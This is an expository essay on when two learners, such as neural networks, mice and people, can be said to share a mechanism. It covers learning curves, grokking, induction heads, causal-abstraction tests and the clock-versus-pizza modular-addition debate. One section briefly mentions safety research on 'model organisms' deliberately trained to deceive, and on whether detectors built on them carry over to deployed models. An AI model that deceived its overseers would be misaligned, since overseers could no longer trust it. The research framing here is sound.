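# Evidence that different learning systems share an underlying mechanism

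## The claim and the evidence usually offered for it

A learning system, or learner, is anything whose performance changes with experience, such as a neural network, a mouse or a person. Researchers often claim that two learning systems work by the same mechanism. A mechanism is the parts, operations and organisation that produce a behaviour or a change in it, described at some stated level of detail. The usual evidence for the claim is that the two systems behave or improve in similar ways.

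Quanta Magazine's *Some Neural Networks Learn Language Like Humans* describes a typical case. The linguist Gašper Beguš and his colleagues played the syllable "bah" to 14 English speakers and 15 Spanish speakers and recorded electrical activity in their brainstems. They then fed the same sound to neural networks trained on English or on Spanish. The signals had very similar shapes, and the English response came about a thousandth of a second before the Spanish one in both people and networks. Beguš concluded that the two are "likely processing things in a similar fashion". The networks had finished training and the listeners already spoke their languages, so the experiment compares how they process a sound and is only indirect evidence about how they learned to do so.

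### Training a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. In the most common form of training, a researcher supplies a training set of examples, each pairing an input with the required output. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs fall from the required ones. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly shifting every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

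new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the loss)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Gradient descent is a learning rule, a procedure by which experience changes a learner. Many researchers add weight decay, which pulls each weight towards zero at every step and so discourages solutions that need large weights. Settings the researcher chooses, such as the learning rate and the strength of weight decay, are called hyperparameters.

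A random seed is a number that determines the computer's random choices, including the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two networks that differ only in their seed can end training with quite different weights, so careful experimenters repeat each run with several seeds.

A network can reach a low loss on the training set without finding the underlying pattern. Researchers therefore hold back a test set that is not used to adjust the weights. *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) describes overfitting as the gap between performance on the two sets when the network has memorised its training examples and does worse on new ones. Success on new examples is called generalisation.

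### Learning curves, phase transitions and grokking

A learning curve plots performance or error against trials, training steps, amount of data or computation. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) uses the term for performance on new examples plotted against the number of training examples. *LCDB 1.1* (2025) calls this the sample-wise curve and distinguishes it from the epoch-wise curve, which follows a network through its training iterations. Novikov adds the scaling law, which relates loss to model size, data and computation. For a mouse or a person, each trial usually adds both data and practice, but a network can take thousands of further steps on the same data. A comparison of their learning curves therefore has to state what each horizontal axis measures.

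A phase transition in learning is an abrupt change in performance or internal structure during training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues documented one in transformers, the networks behind current language models, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They measured in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads further into a text, by comparing the loss on the 50th and 500th tokens (words or pieces of words). In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from under 0.15 to roughly 0.4 nats, a unit of loss, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed level. Over the same period, the models developed induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it will come next.

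The term "phase transition" has a stricter meaning in physics, where it is a change of state with measurable critical behaviour. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) relays a caution that the term is a metaphor in deep learning, because training runs far from thermodynamic equilibrium. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a capability may emerge suddenly while the mechanism beneath it develops gradually.

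Grokking, or delayed generalisation, is when a learner succeeds on new examples long after it has mastered its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97 (arithmetic that wraps round at 97) and tested it on the other half. The network was nearly perfect on the training half within 1,000 steps, but it showed very little sign of generalising before 100,000 steps and took close to a million to master the test half. On a related task, when the network had only 25 to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. Weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training, but the million-step run did not use it. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also finds grokking without weight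 decay, in a simple model. In that model, the delay depends jointly on starting weights, signal strength, regularisation (pressure towards simpler solutions) and the ratio of examples to dimensions.

The definition fits large language models less well. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that these models see most of their training text about once, so they never train for long on a fixed set of examples they have already mastered. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) works around this by using exposure to training text to split grammatical test items into two groups, which stand in for a training set and a test set. Two studies that both report grokking may therefore have measured rather different things.

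### The three comparisons

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the boldest claim about what different networks share, "strong universality", which holds that the same core features and circuits arise in all networks with similar tasks, data and training techniques. A circuit is a group of components that together carry out a computation. The evidence favours only a weaker version. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on group composition, a family of mathematical operations that includes modular addition. They worked out the algorithm from the weights and checked it by disabling components. All the networks used circuits from one family, but which of those circuits a given network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*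 (2024) reports a finding that two models with the same architecture but different starting weights can develop qualitatively different circuits for modular addition.

Other claims compare a network with an animal or a person. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 207 people to sort pictures of bugs into two classes. A rule based on a single feature correctly classified six of the eight bugs, and the other two were exceptions. They trained a separate network on each participant's exact sequence of 240 trials. People and networks both tended to learn the rule before the exceptions, and both did better when the exceptions were introduced gradually. At the final test, 65.3% of people and 51.4% of networks in the gradual condition followed the rule and its exceptions, compared with 44.4% and 41.3% where the mix of bugs stayed constant.

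The learning curves also look alike, partly because the researchers chose the network's learning rate, internal noise and rate of random error to match average human accuracy. The benefit of gradual exceptions depends less on that choice, since it appeared in 34 of the 35 settings they tried. Rubruck and colleagues do not claim a common learning rule, and they state that biological systems do not learn by gradient descent. In *Do Mice Grok?*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024) draw a similar comparison with mice that kept training on a task they had already mastered. *The New Associationism* (2026) defends networks as a provisional model of human learning, but grants that they train on far more data, use algorithms with no known biological implementation and fail in ways that people do not.

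The remaining comparison is between a small model and a large one. Small models take less compute to retrain and are easier to take apart, and *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) notes that researchers first described circuits and induction heads in models of 1 to 10 million parameters. It also cites work suggesting that small models may differ from large ones in kind, not only in scale. That possibility matters for the work of Olsson and colleagues, who removed induction heads from small models and saw in-context learning fall sharply. They did not have this evidence for their full-scale models, so they relied mainly on correlations and on the smooth continuity of behaviour from small models to large.

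### What a shared mechanism would license

If two learners share a mechanism, a researcher can apply predictions and fixes from one to the other. A change in training that speeds up generalisation in the first should also do so in the second, and a fix for a fault should work in both if it acts on the shared part. A researcher who doesn't know whether the mechanism is shared has to establish each result again in the new system.

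Much safety research depends on carrying results from one system to another in this way. Researchers build "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to show a dangerous behaviour such as deception. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) traces the idea of a controlled stand-in to biology. A detector that works on a model organism may miss the same behaviour in a deployed model if a different mechanism produces it there. *How to train your model organism* (2026) gives this worry some support by citing a finding that interpretability results from such models depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe.

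Remedies developed on one model have a mixed record of working on others. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic had copies of its Claude model work on a method for training a strong model under a weak one's supervision. On two small open models, the best method closed 97% of the performance gap, compared with 23% for human researchers. On Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, it gave no statistically significant improvement, although Anthropic tried only one method and described the trial as early. In August 2026, Anthropic reported fixes for ten kinds of alignment failure that still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those used to develop them. The same report describes success on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, but the automated researcher searched for that remedy directly on Opus 4.8, so the result does not show that a fix found on a small model works on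 a larger one.

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) treats the step from small models to large ones as an assumption that experiments on small models cannot confirm without further experiments at larger scale. It also reports successes, including an accurate forecast of a 67-billion-parameter model's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. Such a forecast requires a stable trend but not a shared mechanism. *CritICL* (2026) finds similar reasoning failures across model sizes and suggests that shared design choices partly explain them, but leaves open whether a common internal mechanism causes them.

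A finding's failure to carry over from one system to another does not prove that their mechanisms differ, because poor tuning can hide a real regularity. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found small models far more sensitive to hyperparameters than large ones. With 4 hyperparameter settings per model size they saw no scaling law, but with 256 they obtained an accurate one.

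### Four kinds of evidence

Similar learning curves are the oldest evidence for a shared mechanism and the easiest to collect. Novikov observes that the curves of early learning machines were qualitatively indistinguishable from those of animals and telegraph operators, but he concludes that a curve's shape mainly reflects the task rather than the learning mechanism.

Similar transitions are a more specific resemblance, since both learners must change abruptly, perhaps after a comparable delay. Researchers can also compare the learners' internal representations, the patterns of activity that stand for features of the input. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reports that networks with different starting weights, architectures and even tasks can form similar representations, though the extent of any match with brains remains controversial.

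To test whether two systems respond similarly to intervention, an experimenter changes something in both and compares the results. Olsson and colleagues did this across models of different depths by altering the architecture so that even a one-layer model could form induction heads. In-context learning then appeared in one-layer models, which had previously shown little of it, and arrived earlier in deeper ones.

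### How much a resemblance should count

The likelihood ratio measures the weight of an observation. It is the probability of the observation if the mechanism is shared, divided by its probability if the mechanism is not shared. Bayes' theorem then gives the rule for changing one's mind:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% chance corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. Suppose, using figures chosen only for illustration, that someone starts at 20% and learns that two systems both improve quickly at first and then level off. If that observation has a probability of 0.95 under a shared mechanism and 0.90 otherwise, the ratio of the two is about 1.06, and the chance rises to 21%. An observation with a probability of 0.60 under a shared mechanism and 0.05 otherwise has a ratio of 12 and would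 raise the chance from 20% to 75%, even though it is less likely under a shared mechanism than the first observation. A ratio below 1 counts against the claim.

The denominator depends on the rival explanations, which account for the same observations without a shared mechanism. One good rival is enough to cap the ratio. If it has a share *w* of the probability that the mechanism is not shared, and predicts the observation with probability *p*, the ratio cannot exceed 1/(*w* × *p*). With *w* at one half and *p* at 0.9, the ceiling is about 2.2, however well the shared mechanism fits the data. Further findings can add rivals. For example, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking (delayed generalisation) in linear regression and Gaussian processes, which are not neural networks. Grokking in two learners is therefore less surprising without a common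 mechanism than it would be if only neural networks showed it.

The same reasoning applies to a mechanism within one system. Induction heads and in-context learning appeared together in dozens of models, so coincidence is a poor explanation. But Olsson and colleagues raise the possibility that the models were learning at that point to combine information across layers, and that this produced both induction heads and other sources of in-context learning. That would also make the two appear together, so their joint appearance does little to show whether induction heads produce most in-context learning. Removing the heads is a better test, because in-context learning from other sources should remain.

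Several resemblances do not automatically make a strong case. Multiplying their likelihood ratios is valid only if the observations are independent of each other both when the mechanism is shared and when it is not. A sudden improvement is part of the learning curve, so counting the similar curve and the similar transition separately partly counts one observation twice.

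## What it means for two learners to share a mechanism

Suppose that two computer programs each receive a stream of numbers and report the average so far. One program keeps only its current estimate and a count, *n*, of the numbers it has seen. It corrects the estimate whenever a new number *x* arrives:

new estimate = old estimate + (*x* − old estimate) / *n*

The other program stores every number in a list and recalculates the average each time. After 2, 4, 6 and 8, both programs output 5. Their outputs match on every other stream as well, so their learning curves are identical. However, they respond differently to an intervention. If an experimenter resets the current estimate to 0 just before a fifth number, 10, arrives, the program with the running estimate outputs 2 and the program with the list outputs 6.

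Whether these programs share a mechanism depends on which of several claims the phrase stands for.

| Claim | What has to match | The two averaging programs |
|---|---|---|
| Same input-output behaviour | The response to every sequence of inputs | Match |
| Same abstract dynamics | The equation for how an overall quantity, such as error, changes with experience | Match |
| Same algorithm | The intermediate quantities and the steps that link them | Differ |
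| Same learning rule | What experience changes inside the learner, and how | Differ |
| Same physical implementation | The kind of physical parts that carry out the steps | Match, if both run on one laptop |

Two learners that match on one row may differ on the row above or below it. The averaging programs can run on the same hardware and still use different algorithms. Chughtai and colleagues trained all their networks by the same learning rule and found different circuits in them, so a shared rule does not guarantee a shared algorithm. Conversely, a programmer could write the weights of a small network by hand, and that network might use the same algorithm as a trained one even though no learning rule produced it.

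### Levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr drew the best-known distinction between levels of explanation in *Vision* (1982). The computational level covers what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers its representations and procedure, and the implementational level covers its physical parts. Learning has no level of its own, so a researcher can apply all three levels either to a trained network or to the process that trained it.

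A mechanism can also be described in more or less detail at each level. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses the example of stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent. The variant Adam adds a particular schedule of updates, and each training run also needs a specific learning rate. Two networks trained with Adam at different learning rates therefore have the same learning rule unless the description is detailed enough to include the learning rate.

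Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Computation and Cognition* (1984), called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same function from inputs to outputs, and strongly equivalent if they do so by the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. Test scores can establish only weak equivalence. For strong equivalence, Pylyshyn looked to further evidence such as response times, since two procedures that always give the same answers may differ in which problems take them longer.

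In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver distinguishes an account of how a system could produce a behaviour from an account of how it actually does. The second kind has to name real parts of the system. To find out whether a part belongs to the mechanism, an experimenter changes the part and watches the behaviour, and also changes the behaviour and watches the part.

Philosophers have long argued over whether systems as physically different as a mouse and a neural network can share a mechanism. Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that pain cannot be one particular brain state, because an octopus can presumably feel pain with a very different brain. Jerry Fodor extended the point in 1974 to every science other than physics. Money, for instance, can be coins, notes or shells, and the laws of economics still hold. This idea is called multiple realisability. If it is right, a mouse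 and a network could share an algorithm despite having no physical parts in common.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale replied in 1999 that the argument compares psychology at a coarse grain with brains at a fine grain. The word "pain" covers many different states, whereas the usual description of the two brains picks out every difference. They argued that when the grains match, the supposed cases of one mental state in many kinds of brain become much harder to find. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), add that a physical difference counts only if it affects how the system does its job. Steel and aluminium corkscrews of the same design work in the same way, but corkscrews with one lever and those with two arguably do not. Whichever side is right, a comparison of two learners has to describe both at the same grain and count only the differences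 that affect the process in question.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Geiger and colleagues make "implements this algorithm" precise with the theory of causal abstraction. A causal model is a list of variables, with a function for each that fixes its value from the values of others. An intervention overrides one of those functions, for instance by holding a variable at a chosen value. Both a neural network and an algorithm can take this form. The network, L, has a variable for every unit, and the algorithm, H, has only a few. A map τ translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and a second map ω translates interventions. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

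τ(L run under *i*) = H run under ω(*i*)

In words, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and making it in the algorithm.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) sets out the stricter version, in which the map divides the network's units into separate groups, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for units that correspond to no variable. A variable can correspond to several units. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network in which one hidden unit holds *x*₁ − *x*₂ when that is positive and zero otherwise, and another does the same for *x*₂ − *x*₁. The two units hold equal values only when the inputs are equal, so together they encode the variable "*x*₁ equals *x*₂".

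The usual way to test for an abstraction is an interchange intervention, which transplants activity from one run of a network into another. Take a network that adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. A researcher proposes that it first computes S = *a* + *b* and then adds *c*, and that a particular group of units, G, carries S. The test needs two inputs, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) calls the base and the source:

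1. Run the network on the source, say (4, 5, 9), and record the activity of G.
2. Run the network on the base, say (1, 2, 3), but overwrite G with the recorded activity.
3. Make the same change in the algorithm. S becomes 4 + 5 = 9, and adding the base's *c* gives 12.

If G carries *a* + *b*, the network should also answer 12. If G carries *b* + *c*, the answer will be 1 + 14 = 15. If G carries only *a*, the answer will be 9, and if nothing in G affects the output, it will stay at 6. All these networks answer ordinary sums correctly, so we can distinguish them only by doing the transplant.

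One pair of inputs can fail to distinguish two hypotheses. With (4, 5, 6) as the source, for example, *a* + *b* and *b* + *c* both predict 12. Researchers therefore repeat the test on many pairs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of cases in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a score of 100% means that the algorithm exactly abstracts the network, and a lower score measures how closely it approximates the network. But as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out, the theory does not specify which interventions to evaluate. In the addition example, both hypotheses would get a perfect score if the experimenter happened to choose only pairs in which *a* and *c* change by the same amount.

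By this definition, two networks share an algorithm if it is an abstraction of both. The maps can differ, so S might be encoded by two units in one network and fifty in the other. Sharing an abstraction means little by itself, because an algorithm with no intermediate steps is an abstraction of every network that gives the right answers. This is Pylyshyn's weak equivalence. At the opposite extreme, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one. The interesting claims lie between these extremes and must name the intermediate variables.

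### When the match comes too easily

Reversible maps can make different algorithms hard to tell apart, even in simple circuits. Suppose one circuit compares *x*₁ with *x*₂, compares *x*₃ with *x*₄, and then checks whether the two results agree. A second circuit makes only the first comparison, computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and copies it to the output. Geiger and colleagues show that a reversible relabelling of the variables turns the second circuit into the first. This works because the first comparison and the final answer together determine the missing second comparison.

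Neural networks need such maps more than circuits do, because they often spread one variable over many units. Researchers pass a layer's activity through a reversible function, called an alignment map, make the swap among the transformed values, and then reverse the transformation. Distributed alignment search trains this map by gradient descent to make the network's answers after the swap match the algorithm's as closely as possible. The method originally allowed only rotations, which assumes that the network encodes its variables linearly, as directions in its activity space.

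In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map between algorithm and network can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof relies on assumptions that they consider reasonable, most importantly that every layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for any required output, each layer has a state that produces it. A complicated enough map can then identify the input from a layer's activity, work out what the algorithm would answer, and set the layer's activity so that the network gives that answer. The network would therefore pass the test because of computation done by the map.

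Their experiments suggest that this is a real danger with flexible maps. In one task, a language model reads a sentence that introduces two people and then has one give something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Sutter and colleagues tested models from the Pythia family with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. With a flexible map, they got perfect interchange accuracy on untrained models of every size, whose weights were still random. The largest model began to learn the task only at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage. A perfect score from such a map therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

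An obvious reply is to restrict the map. When Sutter and colleagues used linear maps, the score followed the model's own performance much more closely and was nearly perfect only once training was complete. They concede that this makes the linear assumption look attractive, but they found no formal argument for it and cite growing evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes a model with an extra neuron that plays no causal role. A linear map can mix that neuron with the direction that controls whether a verb is singular or plural. The subject's gender then appears to control the verb's number, although the model makes no such connection.

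Another reply is to test whether the map works on new cases. Sutter and colleagues found that their flexible maps did well on ordinary unseen examples but failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, so this test is a good safeguard only if the new cases are different enough. They describe the perfect map in their theorem as a form of extreme overfitting. Geiger and colleagues also think that such questions should be settled by generalisation and prediction. They point out that the problem is older than neural networks. Early accounts of computation required only a mapping from physical states to computational states, and a series of "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this was too permissive. David Chalmers responded by requiring the causal relations among a system's parts to match as well.

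Even without flexible maps, a network can match several explanations at once. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that matched them. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

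The median number of explanations from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, so networks trained on many tasks may allow fewer explanations. However, Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in only the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

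Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation of a network needs to be unique. On a pragmatic view, several explanations of the same network are acceptable as long as each helps to predict and control it. If uniqueness matters, they suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal justification for whatever it leaves out. The pragmatic view is harder to defend when comparing two learners, because two explanations that fit the first equally well may predict different things about the second.

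Interchange tests are still useful despite these objections, but a score is hard to interpret on its own. It helps to choose the type of map before looking at the results, and to run the same search on an untrained network and with a rival algorithm. A score of 95% is impressive if the untrained network scores 50%, but very weak evidence if it scores 93%.

### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is a fairly hard test of these definitions, because small networks learn it perfectly and researchers have examined those networks in detail. The sum wraps round at a fixed number *p*, as on a clock face, where 10 + 3 gives 1. Earlier work on grokking (delayed generalisation) had found one algorithm for modular addition in a small transformer. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that closely related networks use a different one.

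Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers 0 to *p* − 1 around a circle. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes this arrangement as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, although only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained met their strict criterion for it.

The "clock" algorithm adds angles. On a twelve-hour dial, 10 lies at 300° and 3 at 90°. Their sum, 390°, is equivalent to 30°, the position of 1. The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies in the direction of 15°, and doubling that angle also gives 30°. All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify which slice of the pizza contains the midpoint.

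The two algorithms differ in the score they give to each candidate answer *c*. With *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, where *k* is a whole number that sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle, the scores are:

clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It shrinks towards zero as *a* and *b* approach opposite sides of the circle, where the midpoint has no clear direction. The pizza algorithm, unlike the clock algorithm, should therefore perform poorly on such pairs.

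Zhong and colleagues checked this with *p* = 59. They compared a standard transformer with one whose attention they held fixed. Attention determines how much information passes from one token to another, and the clock algorithm can use it to multiply the two inputs. Each network represented the numbers on several circles. When the researchers kept only one circle in the fixed-attention network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular differences between *a* and *b*. With three circles, each covering differences where the others do poorly, its accuracy was 91.4%. The standard network's accuracy did not depend on this difference. When they isolated each circle, the pizza formula also accounted for about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, against about 75% for the clock formula.

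They then trained many networks with attention set at levels between fixed and fully learned. The pizza algorithm dominated when attention was closer to fixed, and the clock algorithm when it was closer to fully learned. The boundary was fairly sharp and moved towards fully learned attention in wider networks. They used gradient descent to train all of these networks, and the ones in this comparison answered every test question correctly. On this evidence, the networks share a learning rule and input-output behaviour but not an algorithm.

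### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both algorithms are versions of a more general one. The general algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a small group of numbers, and only 10 is in both groups.

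A prime such as 59 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so the theorem doesn't simplify the problem. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version of the theorem. Each neuron responds to a group of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles, and circles with different spacings produce different groups. The network combines a handful of circles to identify the answer, which no single neuron can do. Their theory predicts that the number of different spacings, or frequencies, should grow only with the logarithm of *p*, and they found this growth in clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention.

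Replacing the activity of neurons with fitted sine waves usually preserved accuracy. Deeper layers of transformers needed a more complicated wave, so the simplest form of the theory does not cover every layer. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, all the architectures favoured frequencies that divide it exactly, as expected from the theorem. The general algorithm does not fit a network with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, which uses about *p*/2 frequencies, far more than the logarithmic count.

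McCracken and colleagues allow that clock and pizza circuits can differ. They compare their general algorithm to a standard method for searching a graph, which a programmer can implement with either of two data structures. Their description and that of Zhong and colleagues could both be correct, because Zhong and colleagues describe how a neural network combines its two inputs, while McCracken and colleagues describe what the combination achieves.

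A later paper by largely the same group, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), contradicts Zhong and colleagues. They examined one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, looking at the input to the first layer of neurons after attention, where the two algorithms should diverge. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the filled disc expected from the pizza algorithm rather than the ring expected from the clock algorithm. They conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. In a third type of network, which received its two inputs side by side instead of added together, the points formed a doughnut-shaped surface in four dimensions.

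This is good evidence that the two released networks are more alike at that point than their names suggest, but they still differ at the output. Zhong and colleagues measured this difference on a scale from 0 to 1, where a lower value means that the network's score for the right answer depends more on the gap between *a* and *b*. The value was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. The shape of the activity in one layer also does not show how later steps use that activity. Even the doughnut can count as a difference or a similarity, because flattening it in the right way produces the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore place all the networks they studied in one class.

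The claim that the clock network and the pizza network share a mechanism is therefore true if "mechanism" means the function they compute or the rule that trained them. It is probably true of the general algorithm that McCracken and colleagues describe, and it remains in dispute for the step that combines the two inputs. Perfect accuracy in both networks supports the claim about the function but cannot distinguish the algorithms. The differences in their outputs are evidence about the algorithm but not about the learning rule. A researcher who claims a shared mechanism has to state the level first. Otherwise, the researcher can respond to any difference by moving to a coarser description that still fits both systems, and no result could count against the claim.

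## Why similar learning curves are weak evidence

Most learning curves show fast improvement at first and then level off, and researchers usually fit one of two formulas to them. In an exponential curve, the remaining error shrinks by the same fraction on every trial. A learner who halves the error in 10 trials will halve it again in the next 10. In a power-law curve, the error shrinks by the same fraction each time the total amount of practice doubles, so each halving takes more practice than the one before. Two learners with the same kind of curve may still learn in different ways, because quite different processes can produce either kind. A group average can also follow one of these curves even when no learner in the group does.

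### The same curve from different causes

Novikov derives both curves from a model in which a learner meets situations one at a time and masters each situation the first time it occurs. The learning level, L, is the probability that the learner has already mastered the next situation. If there are *K* equally frequent situations, the probability that a particular one has not occurred in *t* trials is (1 − 1/*K*)^*t*. On average, therefore,

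L(*t*) = 1 − (1 − 1/*K*)^*t*

This is an exponential curve. With 10 situations, it reaches 65% after 10 trials and 88% after 20. Progress slows because fewer and fewer trials bring anything new.

A very different learner can produce exactly the same numbers. The Rescorla–Wagner rule, a classic model of animal conditioning, keeps one estimate of the reward and corrects it on each trial by a fixed fraction of the error. With a constant reward of 1, a starting estimate of 0 and a fraction of 0.1, the estimate after *t* trials is 1 − 0.9^*t*. The first learner memorises ten separate answers, each completely or not at all, while the second gradually adjusts a single number. Novikov also derives an exponential from gradient descent when the loss has a suitable bowl shape, and notes that earlier writers derived the same curve from the law of radioactive decay.

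Power laws can arise when some situations are much rarer than others. Suppose that the *k*-th most common situation has probability

*p*ₖ = *ζ* × *k*^(−(1 + *β*))

where *β* is a positive number that controls how fast frequency falls with rank, and *ζ* makes the probabilities add up to 1. After *t* trials, the learner has probably met every situation with a probability well above 1/*t* and few of those with a probability well below it. The dividing line falls at a rank proportional to *t*^(1/(1 + *β*)). All the situations beyond rank *k* have a combined probability roughly proportional to *k*^(−*β*). Putting these together gives

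remaining error ∝ *t*^(−*β*/(1 + *β*))

With *β* = 1 the exponent is 1/2, so the learner needs four times as much experience to halve the error. With *β* = 0.5 the exponent is 1/3, so it needs eight times as much. This is the same learner that produced the exponential curve, and only the environment is different.

A power law can also come from a mixture of exponentials. Suppose that each learner's error falls as *e*^(−*λt*), but the rate *λ* varies between learners according to a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions for positive numbers. If the distribution has shape *a* and rate parameter *b*, the average error is

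∫ *e*^(−*λt*) × (gamma density of *λ*) d*λ* = (1 + *t*/*b*)^(−*a*)

which for large *t* is a power law with exponent *a*. The fast learners finish early, so more and more of the remaining error belongs to the slow ones. The average therefore slows down although no individual does. The same thing can happen inside one network. Novikov notes that when the loss is approximately quadratic, gradient descent splits the error into independent components that shrink at different rates, and a gamma-distributed spread of rates produces the same formula.

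Novikov slightly overstates the case by saying that these causes give the same exponent. The value of *β*/(1 + *β*) always lies between 0 and 1, whereas *a* can be any positive number. An exponent of 1.5 would therefore rule out the simplest version of the rare-situations explanation, but an exponent of 0.4 would fit either explanation.

Even a power law and an exponential can be hard to tell apart. Under the power law (1 + *n*/20)⁻², where *n* is the number of trials, 64% of the initial error remains after 5 trials and 44% after 10. An exponential that also reaches 44% after 10 trials has 67% left after 5, and few experiments could detect such a small difference. By trial 100 the curves have separated, with 2.8% of the error left on the power law and 0.03% on the exponential, but on an ordinary plot of accuracy both would look like a flat line near the top.

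Novikov's own model shows that the learner can affect the shape of a learning curve as much as the environment does, although he argues that the shape mainly reflects the environment. If all situations are equally frequent but the chance of mastering a new one depends on how much the learner already knows, the same environment can give an exponential, a power law or an S-shaped curve. The level at which learning stops can also have different causes. In one version of the model it depends on the balance between mastering and forgetting, while in stochastic gradient descent a constant learning rate leaves a residual error proportional to that rate.

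His more cautious conclusion is better supported. He writes that no one can judge the structure of a learning system from its curve, since different causes generate curves of the same shape. The model has serious limitations as an account of learning, and he acknowledges that it leaves out generalisation and the transfer of skills. But the argument holds even if the model is unrealistic, because it requires only that several different processes can produce the same curve.

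### A shared law is not a shared mechanism

The formula *β*/(1 + *β*) appears both in work on how people learn assembly, repair and debugging and in theories of how neural networks improve with more data. Less convincingly, Novikov also treats this recurrence as independent confirmation that learning follows general regularities in natural and artificial systems.

This need not contradict Novikov's view that nothing about structure can be inferred from curves, if "regularities" means only the equation for how error changes with experience. Two learners can share that equation and differ in everything else. Novikov accepts this when he says that the mechanisms in machine learning differ substantially from those in human activity.

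The recurrence of *β*/(1 + *β*) is weaker evidence than it looks, even for a shared equation. Anyone who assumes that situations have heavy-tailed frequencies, and that learners master each one on first meeting it, will get this result because the sum is the same. Agreement between two such derivations mostly confirms the algebra. A stronger test would be to measure how often each situation occurs in both systems, predict both exponents from those frequencies, and compare the predictions with the learning curves. A match would show that the equation holds in both systems, but not how a mechanic or a network stores what it has learned.

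Neural networks alone have several competing explanations. Novikov lists four accounts of why their error falls as a power law:

- some of the skills they need are rare in the training data;
- different components of the error shrink at different rates;
- the exponent depends on the number of dimensions in which the data really vary;
- the task has a hierarchical structure, in which large units are made of smaller ones.

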